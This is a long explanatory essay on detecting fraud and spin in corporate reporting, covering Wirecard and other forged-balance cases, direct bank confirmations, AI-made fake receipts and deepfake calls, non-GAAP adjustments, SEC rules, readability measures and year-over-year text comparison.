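Wirecard, a German payments company, said that partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines processed card payments for it. It claimed that trustees held the proceeds for it in escrow bank accounts. All the financial records of these accounts were forged, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*. In September 2026 the judge in the criminal trial said the court had found no sign that the partner business existed, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026).

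EY approved Wirecard's accounts for nearly a decade. The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY’s Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024) reports that for several years EY did not request crucial account information from the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the cash. A review for the German parliament found that EY had relied on executives' verbal assurances on several key questions. The trial judge said that if EY had acted differently, the fraud would have come out more than a year earlier.

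After the Financial Times published evidence that some of Wirecard's business was invented, the company's supervisory board hired another accounting firm, KPMG, for a special audit in October 2019. Wirecard then said that the money from the disputed business had moved to two banks in the Philippines. In April 2020, KPMG reported that it could not determine whether the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 was real, because it had not received the records it needed, including reliable proof of about €1 billion in bank balances. A few days earlier, Wirecard had told investors that KPMG had found no evidence of manipulated accounts. This description was very favorable to Wirecard, because KPMG had also been unable to find evidence that the money existed.

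EY was still auditing Wirecard's 2019 financial statements in June 2020, when the two Philippine banks told it that the documents about the bank accounts were false. Wirecard admitted on June 18 that €1.9 billion was missing, and it collapsed a week later. Even a visit to the banks might not have been enough, because people presented as bank employees in Manila had reportedly vouched for the accounts in March. One of the banks, BDO, said that one of its officers appeared to have fabricated a certificate.

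Former chief executive Markus Braun and two other managers have been on trial since December 2022. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* reports that the court plans to give its verdict on January 14, 2027, though the verdict could still be delayed. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the Dubai business, has largely confirmed the charges, and the former chief accountant denies taking part. Braun accepts that there was large-scale fraud but says he knew nothing about it, and the judges have said several times that they don't believe him, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Terminprobleme*.

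Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it until March 2026 from taking on new public-interest audit clients, such as listed companies. The Irish Times reports, citing people who know the findings, that the regulator judged the audits negligent, in some cases grossly so, but found no criminal intent.

In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that shareholders can't pursue EY in their joint test case. *Wirecard-Skandal* explains that this procedure covers only false information given to the capital market, and that the lower court had reasoned that Wirecard's managers, not EY, published the accounts. Shareholders can still sue EY individually. In *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), the lead plaintiff's lawyers, Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach, welcome the ruling because those suits can now resume. But they also mention the court's remark that EY is liable only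 if it caused harm intentionally and immorally. Radomsky writes in *Dämpfer für Wirecard-Aktionäre* that two court decisions within days reduced shareholders' chances.

How much EY could owe depends on this question of intent. Kurier's *Wirecard-Krimi* puts shareholders' claims at up to €8.5 billion, and Wirecard's insolvency administrator has sued EY for another €1.5 billion. The Irish Times reports that EY's liability would be capped at €4 million without criminal intent. With that cap, a merely careless auditor would have little to fear from the courts and would check evidence mainly to protect its reputation. EY's reputation seems to be recovering, since wallstreetONLINE's *EY wächst in Deutschland trotz Wirecard-Sanktionen leicht* reports that the insurer Allianz has decided to propose it as auditor for 2027.

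### How much fraud nobody finds

The frauds at Parmalat and Wirecard might have lasted longer if the companies had not needed to produce the money they claimed to have. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales tried to estimate how many frauds stay hidden. They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002, which followed its conviction (overturned in 2005) for obstructing the Enron investigation. Andersen's clients all had to find new auditors, and these auditors, like investors and journalists, had good reason to examine Andersen's old work closely.

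If Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, any difference in how much fraud was detected must be due to this extra scrutiny. Suppose fraud was detected at 9% of Andersen's former clients and 3% of other companies. If the scrutiny found every fraud among the former clients, then 9% of other companies were probably committing fraud too, and only a third of those committing fraud were caught.

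Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. The true share is even lower if the extra scrutiny behind their estimate missed some frauds. They also estimate that 10% of large US listed companies are committing securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

The estimate depends mainly on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Earlier research supports this despite the Enron scandal, finding that they had not needed to correct their accounts more often than the clients of other large auditors. It is also unclear how well the frauds of the late 1990s stock market boom represent those of other periods. The 10% includes many kinds of misstatement, so it doesn't mean that one large company in ten forges bank letters. The estimate is a reasonable starting point for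 an investor who has no particular reason to trust or distrust a company's accounts.

The same researchers studied who exposed 216 US corporate frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. An auditor's approval is therefore weak evidence against fraud unless we know what the auditor checked and with whom.

### Asking the source directly

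Auditors should obtain confirmation from the source, through a channel the company does not control. To confirm a bank balance, an auditor looks up the bank's contact details and sends the request herself, and has the bank reply directly to her. For financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025, a US standard requires auditors to confirm cash held by third parties or to check it directly in an outside source's records.

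The fraud at Peregrine Financial Group, a US futures broker, shows why it matters where a request to confirm a bank balance is sent. The firm's founder, Russell Wasendorf, forged bank statements for nearly 20 years using ordinary software, scanners and printers. When the industry's self-regulatory body wrote to the bank to confirm the balances, its letters went to a post office box that Wasendorf controlled, and he answered them himself. In July 2012 the regulator switched to an electronic system that reached the bank directly. The fraud collapsed within days, with about $200 million missing.

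A direct reply can still be false if the person who sends it is part of the fraud, as the officer at BDO may have been. An auditor can reduce this risk by asking the bank's head office as well as the branch. She can also ask the company to transfer a large sum to an account at another bank, because a transfer is much harder to fake than a letter. To find hidden guarantees like Enron's, she has to ask the bank about all its agreements with the company, since a balance can be correct even if the bank has a claim on the money.

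Outsiders usually can't get information from a company's bank because it is confidential. But a customer can look up a safety certificate in the issuing body's register, and a lender can call the company's customers on phone numbers it found independently. Investors can compare reported cash with the interest the company says it earned. If a company reports €1 billion in the bank and almost no interest when rates are at 3%, it should explain why.

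### Whether AI has made forgery cheaper

AI image generators can now produce a realistic receipt or invoice in seconds. According to AppZen, which sells software for checking expenses, fake AI receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents submitted in September 2025, compared with none a year earlier, the Financial Times reported that October. In a survey by Medius, another software company, about 30% of finance professionals in the US and UK said they had seen more fake receipts since OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024. Both companies profit from concern about fake documents. Neither figure measures how much total fraud has risen, because some employees who now use AI might previously have altered receipts by hand. The figures also concern expense claims, which companies check much less carefully than an auditor should check a bank balance.

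Forged bank letters were already cheap to produce for Parmalat and Peregrine, so lower production costs alone may not matter much for large frauds. In the bank letter example, making the forgery free lowers its expected cost from 60 to 55 and raises the share of worthless companies that forge from two thirds to about four fifths. AI matters more if it also makes forgeries harder to spot. If the chance of getting caught also falls from 25% to 15%, the expected cost drops to 33, every worthless company forges, and the letter is no longer useful as evidence. But if auditors contact the real bank half the time, the expected penalty alone is 110, and forgery is unprofitable however good the letter looks.

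Checks at the source should therefore still work if the auditor actually reaches the source. AI makes it harder to be sure of that because it can imitate people as well as documents. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call in which the other participants, including the finance chief, were AI-generated. So an auditor shouldn't rely on a video call with someone who appears to be a bank employee unless she placed it through the bank's verified number or system.

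Impersonation doesn't require AI either. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that lenders including HPS, an investment firm owned by BlackRock, had accused the telecom entrepreneur Bankim Brahmbhatt of borrowing against invented customer invoices, and that they say they are owed more than $500 million. As part of their checks, the lenders exchanged emails with the supposed customers, but the addresses allegedly used fake domains that resembled those of real telecom companies. Brahmbhatt's lawyer disputed the allegations. If they are true, the lenders made the same mistake as Peregrine's overseer and relied on contact details controlled by the party they were checking.

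Forgeries that are easy to make can also come from outside a company, such as a fake leak about its results, and may reduce what its managers disclose. *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024) extends Dye's model with news that may be real or fake. In the main version, the news can be real only if the manager also has the information. Suppose a rumor says that a company is worth 80, and investors believe that a manager who knew this would have said so. If he says nothing, they conclude that the rumor is fake, which also makes it more likely that he knows nothing. They therefore become less suspicious of his silence and pay more for the company.

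This gives managers with moderately good news a reason to stay silent too. Frenkel and colleagues find that managers withhold the worst news, publish the best and choose at random whether to disclose anything in between, and that they disclose less overall than they would without the outside news. Investors may still know more, because some of the outside news is real. But when a company doesn't respond to a favorable rumor, they can't be sure whether the rumor is false or the manager is silent because it already conveys the good news.

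## Reading performance measures that a company chose itself

A company with many genuine figures can mislead outsiders by publishing only the most flattering ones. Economists call this selective presentation.

### The best of several true numbers

Suppose a company has n measures of its performance, such as sales growth or customer satisfaction. Each measure is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100, independently of the others, and the company publishes only the highest score. On average, n scores divide the scale into n + 1 equal gaps, and the highest is one gap below 100, so the average published score is 100·n/(n + 1).

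| Measures the company has | Average published score | Likely average of all its measures if it publishes a 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 90 |
| 3 | 75 | 60 |
| 9 | 90 | 50 |

A reader who knows how many measures the company chose from can correct for the selection. If 90 is the best of nine scores, the other eight lie between 0 and 90 and should average about 45. All nine would then average about 50, so the company is probably ordinary. A reader who thinks the company has only one measure will conclude from the same true score that it is excellent.

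Comparisons with the previous year make the problem worse. If scores in different years are independent, this year's best measure will have scored 50 on average last year. So a company that publishes the best of its nine scores next to last year's score on the same measure will show an average improvement of 40 points. It can repeat this every year by switching measures, even if the business never improves. If it has to keep the same measure, the score falls back to 50 on average the next year.

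In practice, a company's measures tend to rise and fall together, so nine of them offer less choice than nine independent ones would. Readers also rarely know how many measures the company could have chosen from. Milgrom's skeptical buyer can assume the worst about whatever the seller left out, but only if she knows there was something to leave out.

### From a loss to an adjusted profit

Managers have a similar choice when they report profit. A non-GAAP measure is a performance figure that a company defines itself, outside generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the US rules for financial statements. The company usually starts from its GAAP profit and excludes items that it says don't reflect its normal business. Calcbench (2026), a financial data company, found that 361 companies in the S&P 500 index adjusted their profit or earnings per share for fiscal 2025. The adjustments raised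 their combined profit by $271 billion, and 87% of the companies reported adjusted profit above GAAP profit.

The following made-up company turns a growing loss into a growing profit. The figures are in millions of dollars and ignore tax.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAP profit | −30 | −35 | −60 |
| Amortization of acquired assets | +30 | +30 | +30 |
| Stock-based pay | +25 | +30 | +35 |
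| Restructuring | +10 | +12 | +15 |
| Lawsuit settlement | 0 | 0 | +20 |
| Adjusted profit | 35 | 37 | 40 |

Only the settlement looks like a one-off. If we exclude that and nothing else, the company loses 30, then 35, then 40.

The other three exclusions are real costs that recur every year. Amortization spreads over several years the price of the patents, brands and customer lists that came with an acquisition. It uses no cash now, but the acquisition did, and a company that grows by buying others will have to keep spending cash on them. Stock-based pay uses no cash either, but it gives employees part of the shareholders' ownership. Restructuring costs, such as severance, are mostly paid in cash.

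These are also the most common exclusions at real companies. In *A Decade Later*, Ashby, Christensen and colleagues (2026) collected the exclusions from 550 quarterly reports. Since 2013, about 39% of the reports excluded amortization, 35% restructuring and 34% stock-based pay. More than a third also excluded something too unusual to fit the researchers' categories.

The average S&P 500 company that adjusted its profit listed 6.3 items in 2023, according to Financial Planning's *S&P 500 companies boost profit by stripping more items from earnings*. A company that can either exclude or keep each of six items has 64 definitions of profit to choose from. These definitions overlap too much for the best-of-n formula to apply, but the company can get the highest figure without comparing them, by excluding all the expenses among the six items and keeping all the gains.

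### What the US rules require

Two SEC rules from 2003 limit this choice. Under Regulation G, whenever a public company publishes a non-GAAP measure, it must also give the most directly comparable GAAP figure and a reconciliation, a table like the one above that shows how it got from one to the other. The measure must not be misleading. Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, which applies to documents filed with the SEC, also requires the company to give the GAAP figure equal or greater prominence. KPMG's *Non-GAAP financial measures* lists the instruction that extends this requirement to earnings releases.

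The SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), last updated in December 2022, explains how SEC staff apply these rules. The staff may object to a profit measure that excludes normal, recurring cash expenses needed to run the business. They treat an expense as recurring even if it comes back only occasionally and at irregular intervals, so they would probably question the restructuring costs in the example. Excluding stock-based pay and amortization is safer because they are not cash expenses, although they recur just as reliably. Intelligize's *SEC Weighs in on Tariff Accounting, Just in Time* (2026) reports that the staff also seem to disapprove of excluding tariffs, which companies pay regularly and in cash.

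A company may not call a charge non-recurring, infrequent or unusual if it had a similar one in the past two years or is reasonably likely to have another within two years. This restricts only the description, so the company can still exclude the charge from its performance measure if it drops the label and the measure isn't otherwise misleading.

The staff also say that some measures are so misleading that no explanation can fix them. At a conference in December 2025, SEC officials added that a company can't justify a misleading measure by pointing out that its managers use it (Ho 2025, *SEC Officials*). Once the staff object to an adjustment, the company should normally remove it from its next report, including from the earlier periods shown for comparison.

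The rules may soon change, since the SEC is reviewing Regulation S-K line by line, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026). Enforcement seems likely to continue in the meantime. *Our Proxy Disclosure & Executive Compensation Conferences* (Ervine, 2026) reports that lawyers expect a new accounting unit at the SEC to pursue non-GAAP cases.

For financial years starting in 2027 or later, companies that use international accounting standards will have to include a note in their financial statements describing the performance measures their managers define (Bennett Jones, *CSA Finalizes Amendments To Non-GAAP And Other Financial Measures Disclosure Requirements*, 2026). Auditors check those notes, whereas US non-GAAP measures normally appear outside the audited statements.

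### Whether exclusions help investors

Managers say that exclusions remove one-off items and so give a better idea of future profits, while critics say that they hide costs that will recur. Ashby and colleagues tested this with data from 2003 to 2023. Their full sample has about 230,000 company-quarters, but managers or analysts published a non-GAAP figure for slightly under half of them. They used the non-GAAP earnings and the excluded amounts to predict each company's operating earnings and operating cash flow over the next four quarters. If the excluded items were one-offs, the excluded amounts would not help predict either measure.

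The results partly support both sides. Companies that excluded more expenses later earned less and took in less cash, so the excluded costs tended to return. But from 2013 on, a dollar of non-GAAP earnings was 4.4 times as informative about future operating earnings as a dollar of exclusions, and 9.4 times as informative about future cash flow. In year 3, the company in the example had an adjusted profit of $40 million and exclusions of $100 million. With the study's average weights, its predicted operating earnings are the same as those of a company with an adjusted profit of $17 million to $18 million and no exclusions.

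Both ratios probably make exclusions look more harmless than they are. The study's measure of operating earnings leaves out special items, which normally include restructuring costs, so a company could restructure every year without affecting that measure. Stock-based pay and amortization don't reduce operating cash flow, so the cash flow test can't detect them when they recur. Investors should therefore give more weight to exclusions that have already appeared several years in a row.

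Exclusions have also become worse on this test. They were more than twice as persistent after 2012 as before, meaning that they predicted future results better. Recurring items account for much of the growth in exclusions. The median recurring exclusion rose from 6 cents a share in 2013 to 13 cents in 2023, and 89% of managers' non-GAAP figures now exclude such items, up from 68% in 2003. In 2016, the SEC said it would write to companies that used aggressive measures. Exclusions became less persistent for a while, but their persistence has since returned almost to its 2016 level.

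Financial analysts also publish adjusted earnings, which could serve as an independent check on a company's figure. Among cases where managers or analysts report a non-GAAP figure, only 5% now have one from managers alone, down from 14% before 2013. The decline is encouraging because figures that only managers report have the most persistent exclusions. But analysts' exclusions have also become more persistent, so their agreement is weaker support for a company's figure than it used to be.

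Some evidence suggests that even recurring exclusions can be useful. Illinois CPA Society (2026) summarizes a study of takeovers in which the buyer's share price reacted better when the target regularly published non-GAAP figures. A one-standard-deviation increase in how often the target published them was associated with a share price reaction 0.68 to 1.02 percentage points higher. The researchers found weak evidence that recurring exclusions explained this result. Targets that publish such figures regularly may also just be better run or easier to value.

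### What biased measures cost

Investors who know that managers bias their figures can mark all the figures down, but the bias can still do harm by changing how managers spend money. *Non-GAAP Reporting and Investment* (McClure and Zakolyukina, 2021) estimates this harm with a model of a manager who cares about both cash flow and today's share price.

Each year, the manager decides how much to invest in intangible assets, such as research or a brand. Accounting rules generally count this spending as an immediate expense, so it lowers current earnings. GAAP earnings also include random one-off items. The manager can remove these in a non-GAAP figure, but he can also exclude ordinary expenses to make the company look more profitable, though this hurts his reputation somewhat. Investors see both earnings figures and consider his incentives when they set the share price, but they can't tell how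 much of the adjustment removes one-off items and how much removes ordinary expenses.

McClure and Zakolyukina chose the model's parameters so that simulated companies resembled real ones in investment and earnings. They estimate that about a third of the average adjustment is bias. They checked this against detailed reconciliations that they had not used in the estimate. Recurring items made up 55% of adjustments and recurring cash items made up 14%, which they treat as upper and lower limits on the bias.

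The bias lets managers hide wasteful spending, so they invest too much. When McClure and Zakolyukina remove the bias from the model, investment falls and average firm value rises by just under 1%. The bias therefore lowers firm value even though investors in the model are not fooled on average.

The figure may be too high, because investors in the model see only two totals, whereas real investors get a reconciliation that lists the adjustments, as Regulation G requires. Investors who read it can correct for some of the bias. Those who rely on the headline figure are more like the investors in the model, or worse off if they don't allow for bias at all.

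### One-off gains that stay in

Managers have less reason to exclude one-off items that raise profit. *The Disclosure of Non-GAAP Earnings Following Regulation G* finds that, at companies with such gains, 88.5% of managers mentioned the gain in the earnings announcement, but only 34% gave a figure for earnings per share without it. Before Regulation G, about 62% gave that figure.

Regulation G may have contributed to this, because it restricts the non-GAAP figures a company publishes but doesn't require it to publish any. A company that made $50 million, $30 million of it from selling a building, can report only the GAAP profit of $50 million. According to the staff guidance, an adjusted figure can be misleading if it excludes one-off charges but keeps one-off gains from the same period. A company with only a one-off gain that quarter can avoid the issue by not publishing an adjusted figure.

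The strongest sign of selective presentation is that a company excludes losses but not gains. Curtis, McVay and Whipple (2014) found that fewer than 10% of companies in their sample excluded only gains. But many companies treat both alike. Calcbench reports that in 2025, S&P 500 companies excluded $7.9 billion more in investment gains than in investment losses.

A company that never adjusts its earnings isn't being selective, as long as it points out large gains. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta report earnings per share only under GAAP. According to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026), all three pointed out unusual gains in their releases for the first quarter of 2026, including $16.8 billion that Amazon made on its investments in Anthropic. Meta also said how much lower its earnings per share would have been without an $8 billion tax benefit.

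### Checks on an earnings release

A reader can find recurring exclusions by comparing several years of reconciliations. Any item that appears in most years is a normal cost, whatever the company calls it. Adding up the years also captures costs that are large but irregular. Over three years, the company in the example reported adjusted profits of $112 million and GAAP losses of $125 million, and only $20 million of the $237 million difference came from a one-off item.

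When a company changes a definition, a reader needs to recalculate the new result under the old definition to compare it with earlier years. Suppose the company in the example had started excluding stock-based pay only in year 3. Its published adjusted profit would have gone from 10 to 7 to 40, but the year 3 figure would have been 5 under the old definition. SEC staff expect companies to disclose and explain such a change, and sometimes to restate the earlier years, so an unexplained jump is a warning sign.

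A measure that disappears after a bad year is more suspicious than one the company never published. The company almost certainly still has the figure, and it can't easily claim that publishing it would help competitors when it has done so for years. In February 2019, Twitter reported that its monthly users had fallen to 321 million from 330 million a year earlier, and said it would soon stop publishing the number. It introduced a replacement, a count of daily users who could see advertisements, which had risen 9%. Twitter made the change when the old measure was falling, though daily use may well be the better measure for a company that sells advertising.

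Some companies drop a measure while it still looks good. In April 2024, just after adding more than 9 million subscribers in a quarter, Netflix announced that it would stop reporting subscriber numbers the following year. Its managers may have expected growth to slow, but they had no bad result to hide at the time. A company may also drop a measure because the SEC objected to it. Readers can check this later because the SEC publishes its letters to companies after it finishes a review, though Intelligize reports that the letters were coming out about five months late in 2026.

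The order of the figures shows what the company wants readers to notice. Under the staff guidance, a company should not put an adjusted figure before the matching GAAP figure or in larger type. It also should not describe the adjusted figure with a phrase such as "record performance" unless it gives the GAAP figure an equally prominent description. Deloitte's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Metrics* quotes a letter in which the staff told a company to stop discussing its adjusted EBITDA (a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) ahead of its net loss.

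The prominence rule applies only to how an adjusted figure is presented relative to its GAAP counterpart. A company can still lead each quarter's release with whichever of sales growth, cash flow or profit looks best. Readers can list the headline measures from the last eight releases and look up how each did in the latest quarter. Most will still be in the tables further down the release.

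## Reading long, vague or standard wording

A company can publish an unfavorable fact and still keep most readers from noticing it, for example by putting it on page 140 of its annual report in a long sentence full of legal terms. Researchers call this obfuscation. Every statement in the report is true, but finding and understanding the fact takes so much work that few people do it.

### Why hard reading can hide bad news

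If every company can easily write clearly, obfuscation should in principle fail as silence does, because readers will treat an unreadable report as bad news. But some businesses are hard to describe. An insurer's report will be difficult however honest its managers are, so a reader who can't follow it doesn't know whether the business or the managers made it hard to read.

In the earlier example with values from 0 to 100, suppose the quarter of companies that knew nothing instead have businesses too complicated to describe simply, while the rest can choose how clearly they write. Investors who can't decode an unreadable report then pay 33.3 for the company, as they did for a silent one, and every company worth less than that writes unreadably if it can.

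In practice, some readers decode unreadable reports. If analysts decode half of them and publish the values, the same companies still gain by writing unreadably, but only half as much. A company worth 20 gains 6.7 on average instead of 13.3. Investors who can't decode a report themselves are most at risk of overpaying. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* models a manager who must disclose something but can make it so complex that only sophisticated investors understand it.

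### Measuring how hard a text is

The most common measure is the Fog index, which Robert Gunning developed to estimate how many years of schooling a person needs to understand a text on first reading:

Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of complex words),

where a complex word has three or more syllables. On the usual scale, 12 to 14 is ideal and 18 or more is unreadable.

Here is an invented sentence of the kind found in the risk-factor section of an annual report, where a company lists what could go wrong:

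"In the event that the agreement with the Company's principal customer, which currently represents approximately half of consolidated revenue, is not renewed upon its expiration in June, the Company's financial condition and operating results could be materially and adversely affected."

A plain version would read, "One customer brings in about half of our sales. Its contract ends in June. If it does not renew, our profit could fall sharply."

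| | Words | Sentences | Complex words | Fog index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 1 | 17 (42.5%) | 0.4 × (40 + 42.5) = 33 |
| Plain version | 24 | 3 | 1 (4.2%) | 0.4 × (8 + 4.2) = 4.9 |

Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald objected in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (2014) that many of the words the Fog index counts as complex are ordinary business words that any investor knows. In the invented sentence, these include "agreement", "Company's", "customer", "revenue", "financial" and "operating". Without them, its score falls from 33 to 26. They suggested using the computer file's size instead, and found that larger files were followed by more volatile share prices and larger earnings surprises. They later built a list of words that indicate a complex business. Neither measure relies on counting syllables, but a large file can just as easily come from a company with many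 subsidiaries as from one that is hiding something.

The Fog index also can't detect vagueness. "Our results may vary" scores 1.6, far better than the plain version above, but gives the reader no useful information. A better test is to count how often a text mentions particular people, places, organizations, dates or amounts. Ole-Kristian Hope and colleagues (2016) found that share prices reacted more to risk disclosures that were more specific by this measure.

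Vague wording can also mislead when it describes a past event as a possibility. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had warned investors for more than two years that someone might misuse its users' data, although it knew that a developer had already done so. Facebook did not admit or deny the charges. When a risk factor says that something "could" happen, an investor can ask the company whether it already has.

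### Whether difficult reports hide anything

*Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence* (Li, 2008) was the first large study of how readable annual reports are. A 2006 draft covers the text, without tables, of 55,719 reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2004. The reports had an average Fog index of 19.4, compared with 15.2 for Wall Street Journal editorials.

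Li found that less profitable companies wrote reports that were slightly harder to read. The Fog index was about 0.05 lower at the 75th percentile of profitability than at the 25th. Managers have little reason to hide a bad year in the text when the accounts show it anyway. They have more reason to hide that a good year won't last, and Li found a larger effect there. Among profitable companies, about 5 cents less of each dollar of profit recurred the next year at a Fog index of 20.2 (the 75th percentile) than at 18.4 (the 25th). The effect was stronger where executives held more unexercised stock options, which give them a reason to keep the share price up.

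Two of Li's other results fit the obfuscation theory less well. Companies with lasting losses also have something to hide, but their reports were no harder to read than those of companies with temporary losses. Reports that were hard to read also did not predict lower share prices over the next four years, so investors seem to have understood what they implied. A temporary profit may simply take more explaining, because an honest report has to describe its source, such as an unusual tax settlement.

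An apparent effect of wording may also be due to the numbers in a text. Siano and Wysocki find that the share of numbers in the text is closely related to its readability scores and largely accounts for earlier findings about readability.

Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, tried to separate complexity that conveys information from complexity that obscures it. They used earnings calls, in which managers present the quarter's results and then answer analysts' questions. Analysts discuss the same business but have no obvious reason to obscure it, so the complexity of their language serves as a benchmark. Roughly, if the benchmark for a manager is a Fog index of 13 and the manager speaks at 16, the extra three points count as obfuscation.

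Bushee and colleagues then compared both parts with the liquidity of the company's shares, or how easily they traded. When some investors know much more than others, the rest are wary of trading, so each trade moves the price further. Complexity that matched the benchmark was associated with easier trading, and excess complexity with harder trading. Arnold (2018) summarizes the study for investment professionals in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures* and puts the loss of liquidity from obfuscation at up to 12%.

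The benchmark is imperfect because analysts may pick up a manager's jargon when they question him about it, which would make some obfuscation look like information. The two parts still had opposite effects, even though this error would make them harder to tell apart. Bushee and Huang (2024), in *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, find that the informative part also signals better earnings growth and the obfuscating part worse growth.

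Technical language alone is not a warning sign. Barth, Mansouri and Woebbeking (2025) find that precise technical terms help experts exchange information on earnings calls. A customer without that expertise may not follow, but that doesn't mean the managers are hiding anything. It is fairer to compare the wording with how competitors, or the company's own analysts, describe the same subject.

### Why annual reports became so long

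*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) studied 75,991 10-Ks, the annual reports that US public companies file with the SEC. The median report grew from 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. Reports also became more repetitive, less specific and more alike across companies. Generic text that could appear in almost any company's report is called boilerplate.

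Dyer and colleagues sorted the text into 150 topics, using a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. Three topics accounted for virtually all the growth. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Ever-Expanding 10-K* links each of the three to a rule: an accounting standard on fair value, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's requirement to report on internal controls, and Item 1A, which made risk factors mandatory in annual reports. When a rule hardly applied to a company, the company often complied with especially generic text.

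In October 2026 SEC chairman Paul Atkins told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that an 80-page risk-factor section is "crazy" and that companies can "obfuscate so much by too much disclosure". That month the AI company Anthropic filed for a stock market listing with 90 pages of risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Offers Details on Planned Disclosure Rule Reforms* reports that the SEC expected two or three pages when it extended the risk-factor requirement to annual reports in 2005. In 2020 the SEC required a summary for sections longer than 15 pages, and many companies added one but kept the long list.

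Companies can reply that a long list of risks protects them in court. US law shields some forecasts from lawsuits if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompany them, and a shareholder can't easily claim that a company hid a risk it listed. Atkins largely agrees. He has said companies list nearly every possible problem to guard against "hindsight litigation", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026), and the SEC is considering narrower requirements.

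Legal reasons could still have lengthened reports even though Dyer and colleagues find that litigation risk explains little of the growth, because they measure how that risk differs between companies and over time. A rule that gives every company a new section and a legal reason to fill it would lengthen all reports at once, and they would attribute that growth to the rule. Old warnings also accumulate. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard (2007) found that companies revise their cautionary language more when the risk of a lawsuit is higher but don't remove the old language when the risk falls.

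A long disclosure is weak evidence that a company wants to hide something, though length makes hiding easier. If a company had to list its ten most serious risks in order, a reader could infer that any missing risk was less serious than the tenth. The reader can't infer this from a list of 200 risks in no clear order.

### Comparing this year's text with last year's

One advantage of boilerplate is that changes to it stand out. If a company rewrites a paragraph it has published unchanged for five years, someone probably had a reason.

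*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) uses the medical products company Baxter as an example. In its report for 2008, Baxter wrote that it might have to take additional charges related to its Colleague infusion pumps. In its report for 2009, filed on February 23, 2010, it changed the same sentence to mention "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". Its share price hardly moved after the filing. The New York Times reported in late April that regulators were tightening the rules for such pumps, and in early May that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell more than 20% in the two weeks around these articles.

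Jaccard similarity is one simple measure of such a change. It is the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. The old Baxter sentence has 15 distinct words. The new one keeps them all and adds five, so the similarity is 15/20, or 0.75.

Cohen and colleagues applied this and three similar measures to the annual and quarterly reports of US public companies from 1995 to 2014. They compared each report with the one from the same period a year earlier, and each month sorted companies into five groups by how much their text had changed. An investor who bought the group that changed least and bet against the group that changed most would have earned 0.34% to 0.58% a month, after adjusting for ordinary market risks. When they counted only changes to the risk-factor section, the return was 1.88% a month, though that estimate is less certain.

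About 86% of the changes were negative in tone, perhaps because shareholders mostly sue over bad news that a company left out. The positive changes predicted gains. Prices reacted only months after companies filed the reports, when the news came out some other way. The later price movement was smaller when many investors had downloaded both years' reports, which suggests that most investors hadn't compared the two.

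These results are more useful than readability scores for assessing a single company. Comparing a company's report with its earlier ones removes most of the reading difficulty that comes from the business itself, and Li found that hard-to-read reports in general did not predict returns. But a change in wording can have an innocent cause, such as a new law firm or an acquisition. The trading profits may also have shrunk since 2014, because anyone can now make the comparison in seconds.

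### When machines read and write the reports

Companies have long known that computers read their filings. Sean Cao, Wei Jiang and colleagues estimate in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023) that automated downloads of US annual and quarterly reports rose from under 400,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. Many trading programs judged a report's tone by counting negative words, and in 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a widely used list of such words for finance. After that, companies with more machine readers used fewer words from the list but did not cut negative words from an older, general list in the same way, apparently because they had learned which words the programs were counting.

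Swapping words is less likely to fool a language model, which can recognize bad news in many phrasings. In *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn and Valeri Nikolaev used an early ChatGPT model to summarize annual reports and earnings calls. The summaries were much shorter than the originals, and their tone explained the share price reaction better than the originals' tone did. The researchers call the proportion of text that the model removes "bloat", so a 10,000-word document cut to 2,500 words has a bloat of 75%. Companies with more bloated documents had less efficient share prices.

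This test can fail to penalize a summary for leaving out hidden news, because it measures how well the summary explains the market's immediate reaction. The market did not react to Baxter's new wording, so a summary that left out the change would have scored just as well. A reader looking for hidden news should give a model both years' reports, ask what has changed in meaning, and check the passages it cites.

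Language models also make it easy for companies to rewrite text. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that models had produced or heavily modified up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases by late 2024. Lawyers review SEC filings more closely, so the share there may be lower. If a company has a model rephrase its whole report every year, comparing word counts will show changes throughout, and the important one won't stand out. A model that compares meaning can still find it, and a complete rewrite with no obvious reason is worth asking about.

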